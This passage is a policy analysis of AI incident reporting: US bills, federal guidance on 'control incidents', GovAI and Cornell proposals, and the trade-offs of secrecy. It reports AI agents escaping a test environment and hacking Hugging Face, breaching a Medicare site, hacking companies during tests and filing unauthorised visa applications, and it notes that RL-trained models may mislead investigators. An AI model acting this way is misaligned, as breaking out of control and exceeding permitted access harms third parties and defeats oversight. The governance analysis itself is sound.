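Congress has considered collecting reports on a much wider range of problems. H.R. 9333, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would create a national database of AI flaws. The House Science Committee approved it 35 to 0 in June 2026. The committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* lists it in a package of AI bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the AI bills passed by committees over the summer had reached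 the House floor.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have NIST set up a voluntary system for reporting AI incidents, either by creating a new database or by changing an existing one. The obvious existing candidate is the National Vulnerability Database, but NIST no longer tries to enrich every record there.

The bill authorizes no money. It lets NIST sign cooperative agreements with outside organizations to develop the system, and these usually come with federal funds. But the sentence on who may maintain the database doesn't mention agreements or payment. An operator could get a grant to build the database and then have to find the money to run it, as the operators of many scientific databases have had to do. Another bill approved by the committee would authorize funding for NIST's AI standards center, according to Roll Call's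 *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but that funding isn't a budget for the flaw database.

The only official cost estimate is for an earlier bill. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) estimates that NIST would need three employees, at a cost of $3 million over five years, if Congress provided the money. That bill called for NIST to update the National Vulnerability Database and plan a reporting process. H.R. 9333 calls for a working national database, so three employees would probably not be enough.

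Existing nonprofits might qualify to run it. The bill allows universities, "research institutions" and groups of them. It uses the Small Business Act's definition of a research institution, which covers federally funded research centers and nonprofits that operate exclusively for scientific or educational purposes. The Responsible AI Collaborative could reasonably claim to meet that definition, and MITRE could do so easily because it already operates federally funded research centers. NIST would choose the operator. The bill doesn't bar NIST from choosing one that takes money from AI developers, and it doesn't require the data to be free or open to copying.

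H.R. 9333 would also require much more of NIST on flaws than on incidents. NIST would have to provide a database of flaws, but for incidents it would only bring people together to consider a voluntary process and judge whether tracking is worth the cost. It would report to Congress within three years. McGregor saw the bill as a possible route to wider collection, but it sets no date for including harm to people, and the closest it comes is the deadline for that report.

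### A compulsory file that stays closed

H.R. 9477 takes the opposite approach. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on June 25, 2026. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows it with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and no amendments. Under U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers are powerful enough to count. Those developers would then have seven days to report certain events, including:

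- a model that tries to evade human oversight or get into systems without permission
- a serious attempt to steal a model's weights
- signs that a model could help people attack important software or build weapons of mass destruction
- a near miss that did no serious harm only because of luck or somebody else's actions

The list is far better than the states' definition for learning from mistakes, because a developer wouldn't have to wait until somebody was hurt before reporting. The penalties are also higher. Each violation could cost $2 million, compared with New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation. Each day counts separately, so a report 30 days late could in principle cost $60 million.

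The bill would give the public no information from the reports, not even a yearly summary. The Secretary would tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about the reports and could share them with other agencies. The bill exempts the reports from federal, state and local disclosure laws. It also bars anyone from using a report in court against the developer that filed it, and governments from using the information to regulate that developer. A victim could still sue using evidence from elsewhere, but a victim who didn't know about the incident would have no reason to look for that evidence.

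The bill gives developers broader protection than pilots get, since aviation's reporting program excludes accidents and crimes. Pilots report voluntarily and need more encouragement than a company facing daily fines, which is an argument for giving developers less protection than pilots.

H.R. 9477 could also weaken New York's channel. The state's office may let developers follow an equivalent federal standard if they send New York a copy of each report at the same time. This is a sensible safeguard because two governments would hold the report. But if the bill became that standard, its limits on how reports are used might prevent New York from acting on its copy.

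A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, comes from a larger package called the Great American AI Act. It would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, July 2026). Its definition of a critical safety incident copies much of California's but drops the requirement of death or injury from two of the four parts, so losing control of a model would count as an incident even if no one is killed or injured (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*).

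### What the White House set up in the autumn

While Congress waited, the Trump administration made its own arrangements, starting with a framework for testing powerful models before release, which it explained to companies in private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that the final version had no process for public incident reporting. Semafor quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calling the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". A Semafor columnist argued that the government wasn't hiding much because it hadn't yet worked out its methods.

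In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version failed to load. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI) then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force then held its first formal meeting and asked Emil Michael, Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. No statute backs this requirement, and the White House could change or abandon the process at any time.

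A day later, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their own guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). (The NSA, or National Security Agency, handles electronic intelligence and helps protect government systems.) It sets out ten voluntary practices, the last three of which are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The guidance covers "control incidents", in which an AI agent breaks the limits its operator set by taking significant actions that nobody told it to take, whether or not they cause harm. According to Hoefer, the guidance also covers near misses and asks developers to preserve evidence and keep logs that are hard to tamper with.

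This definition is better than any in the state laws, and it would clearly cover the visa applications. But a company that ignores the guidance faces no penalty. New York could change that for some developers, because its law lets the office accept a federal guidance document as an equivalent standard if the office finds it at least as strict as the state's own reporting rule. A developer that chose to follow the guidance would then break state law by failing to meet it.

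Sharing lessons between companies is still mostly a plan. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the slides from a May workshop with more than 400 participants, distinguishes formal reports to an authority from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. NIST's findings, published in November as *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), list incident information sharing among the areas for future work.

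### When the holder is also a customer

Michael's appointment could discourage frank reporting, because his department buys AI and is in a legal fight with one of the companies that would report to it. In May 2026 the Pentagon argued in a federal appeals court that it couldn't rely on Anthropic because the company might withdraw its service for "ideological" reasons. A judge said she saw no evidence of the malice that Michael's memo alleged. Axios pointed out that the Pentagon was also looking to use Anthropic's technology. Anthropic's lawyers might reasonably wonder whether a frank report to Michael would be used in the next dispute.

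A buyer such as the military can be a reasonable holder of incident reports. It needs to know how a product fails before depending on it, so it has good reason to want full and honest reports. But that need gives it no reason to publish them, and it may prefer to keep rivals and voters from knowing which of its suppliers' models have failed.

A different problem arises when the department that holds the reports also promotes AI. Commerce, which would hold them under H.R. 9477, runs a program to sell American AI abroad, and a long record of an American company's failures could make those sales harder. The conflict of interest is clearest when the failures are a government's own. New York's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the state's records will have a gap there no matter how diligent its staff are.

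None of this shows that an official has buried a report, and the new process is too new to judge. But a different choice of who holds the reports can lower that risk. NASA holds pilots' reports, and its counterpart for AI would be a body that neither buys the models nor disciplines their developers. NIST comes fairly close, but it is part of the Commerce Department. New York's financial regulator has no obvious reason to promote frontier models or hide their failures, though the banks it supervises buy them.

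### The Hugging Face case

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment during a security evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. This was a serious failure of control, and most people would probably expect the law to require a report.

| Channel | Did it cover the incident, or would it? | What the public gets from it |
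|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, according to state officials | Nothing |
| New York's law, from 2027 | Probably not, because the definition is the same | An anonymized yearly summary, if the incident qualified |
| EU AI Act | Disputed, but OpenAI notified the authorities | No right to see the notification |
| H.R. 9333 | Only if somebody volunteered the underlying flaw | Whatever NIST decided to release |
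| H.R. 9477 | Arguable, because it exempts some behavior during tests | Nothing |
| Federal guidance of October | Yes, as a control incident | Whatever the developer chose to share |

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, reports both the Californian officials' view and OpenAI's notification to the EU. The officials' view follows from California's definition, since nobody was injured. The EU's position is less clear. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains that the incident arguably falls outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, because it caused no death, injury, rights violation, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but that guidance isn't binding.

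Still, the EU channel led to an inquiry, which the AI Office began after judging OpenAI's disclosure insufficient, as Fischer and Presta report. In early December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly before the end of the month. The editors of an incident database can write that a company's account looks incomplete, but they can't open a formal investigation or require the company to disclose more.

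The public's knowledge came instead from OpenAI's technical report and from an investigation that OpenAI let METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, conduct. GovAI says that such voluntary investigations found concrete lessons but that their limited scope left important questions open. OpenAI deserves some credit for allowing an outside investigation, but the choice was its own, and another company may refuse.

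Other cases suggest this worry is real. After OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached an Australian Medicare statistics website, it took a month to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologized. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition of a critical safety incident. A reporting law that misses all of these cases is a poor way to learn about loss of control, one of its drafters' main concerns.

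### Two proposals for wider reporting

GovAI's brief, dated September 2026, makes seven recommendations. The first two, which would have settled the Hugging Face question, are to require reports of near misses and to include incidents during training, testing and internal use. To improve the evidence, independent investigators should examine the most serious cases, developers should preserve specified data, and there should be more reliable ways to tell which agent did what. GovAI also wants to try "safe harbor" arrangements that protect companies that report early and frankly. Finally, developers should have to plan repairs, somebody should check that they carry them out, and the lessons should be shared with other developers.

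These recommendations would make the incident file much better, but as GovAI summarizes them, they would do little to let outsiders read it, because the lessons go to "industry". A hospital that uses a model, or a researcher who studies failures across companies, would still depend on what the developer chose to publish. Adding a short public account of each investigation would fix this without changing the rest of the proposal.

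The Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University thinks that the laws cover too few models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that a threshold based on computing power misses much of the risk from AI agents, which depends on how independently they act, where people use them and which tools they have access to. They cite a University of Toronto experiment in which publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that adapted as it spread. A law limited to models from very large training runs would not cover such a worm.

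Matias and Zhang's second point, which is harder for any developer-based law to address, is that a company that releases a model's weights openly can't see what happens when other people run the model on their own computers. They therefore want reports from everyone in the supply chain, including the firms that build and deploy agents. They also warn that models trained by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards good results) have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this. If they are right, even an honest company's report could be wrong because its model misled the people who wrote it.

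The lab also wants cheaper ways to report and strong rules on conflicts of interest, because New York's law gives some companies a reason not to report incidents. Its approach would catch many more incidents than GovAI's, but it would cost more, because thousands of small firms would need to understand the rules and an office built to read a few reports a year would have to sort through far more. GovAI's narrower scheme would be easier to start with, but it would not help most people harmed by AI.

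### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons not to publish everything. An incident report may describe a weakness that the developer hasn't fixed and that criminals could exploit. It may also contain customers' conversations, an employee's name or real trade secrets, although companies tend to apply the trade secret label too broadly.

The main argument for keeping reports confidential is that it encourages candor. Hoefer, like McGregor, worries that the most honest reports would also be the most useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Thierer similarly warned in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that reporting could invite lawsuits. He also warned that very broad requirements can produce information nobody uses, and preferred a system limited to critical incidents.

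Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that has called for a national incident database, answered that reporting could lower a company's legal risk. A company that took part, learned from others' incidents and fixed its product would have evidence that it had acted reasonably. This argument is plausible for careful companies, but less reassuring for a company that reported a problem and did nothing before someone was hurt.

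The reasons for secrecy justify delaying and redacting reports much better than they justify permanently exempting whole reports from disclosure. A security weakness is no longer a good reason for secrecy once the developer has fixed it, and CVE has published flaws in commercial software for decades. A public summary can leave out names and private conversations. As for lawsuits, H.R. 9477 combines two protections that lawmakers could separate. A law could bar plaintiffs from using a report as evidence and still let everyone read it. Companies would object, correctly, that lawyers could learn from a published report where to look, but so could the people who were harmed.

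Secrecy also hurts developers. McGregor told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one. Airlines benefit because passengers can find out how safe flying is per mile.

### What each kind of record could give the other

Official files could supply three kinds of information that public repositories mostly lack. They could include failures that a company caught itself, which rarely appear in the AI Incident Database. They could establish causes, because an authority with the right powers can demand logs, while a repository's editor has only news stories. They could also show how much people used the product. Twenty incidents in a billion conversations call for a different response than twenty in ten thousand, but press reports usually don't include the usage figures needed to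 distinguish the two cases.

Public repositories hold reports that the official channels were not designed to collect, including wrongful benefit decisions, fabricated court citations, voice-cloning scams and failures by government agencies. They also cover small developers and products whose makers nobody can identify. They use one set of rules across many countries, whereas a company that operates in California, New York and the European Union may have to report the same event under three different deadlines, or not have to report it at all. People who have downloaded copies of the data will still have them if the government changes.

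The two kinds of record would be more useful if they could be matched. A regulator could publish a notice for each report, giving the month, the type of incident and, if the incident is already public, its number in an outside repository. For a well-known incident, the notice would reveal almost nothing new except that the developer had reported it. Without such notices, outsiders can only compare totals. Even then, if New York's first summary in 2028 lists no critical incidents while the AI Incident Database lists three that seem to meet the legal definition, a legislator could ask the regulator about the difference.
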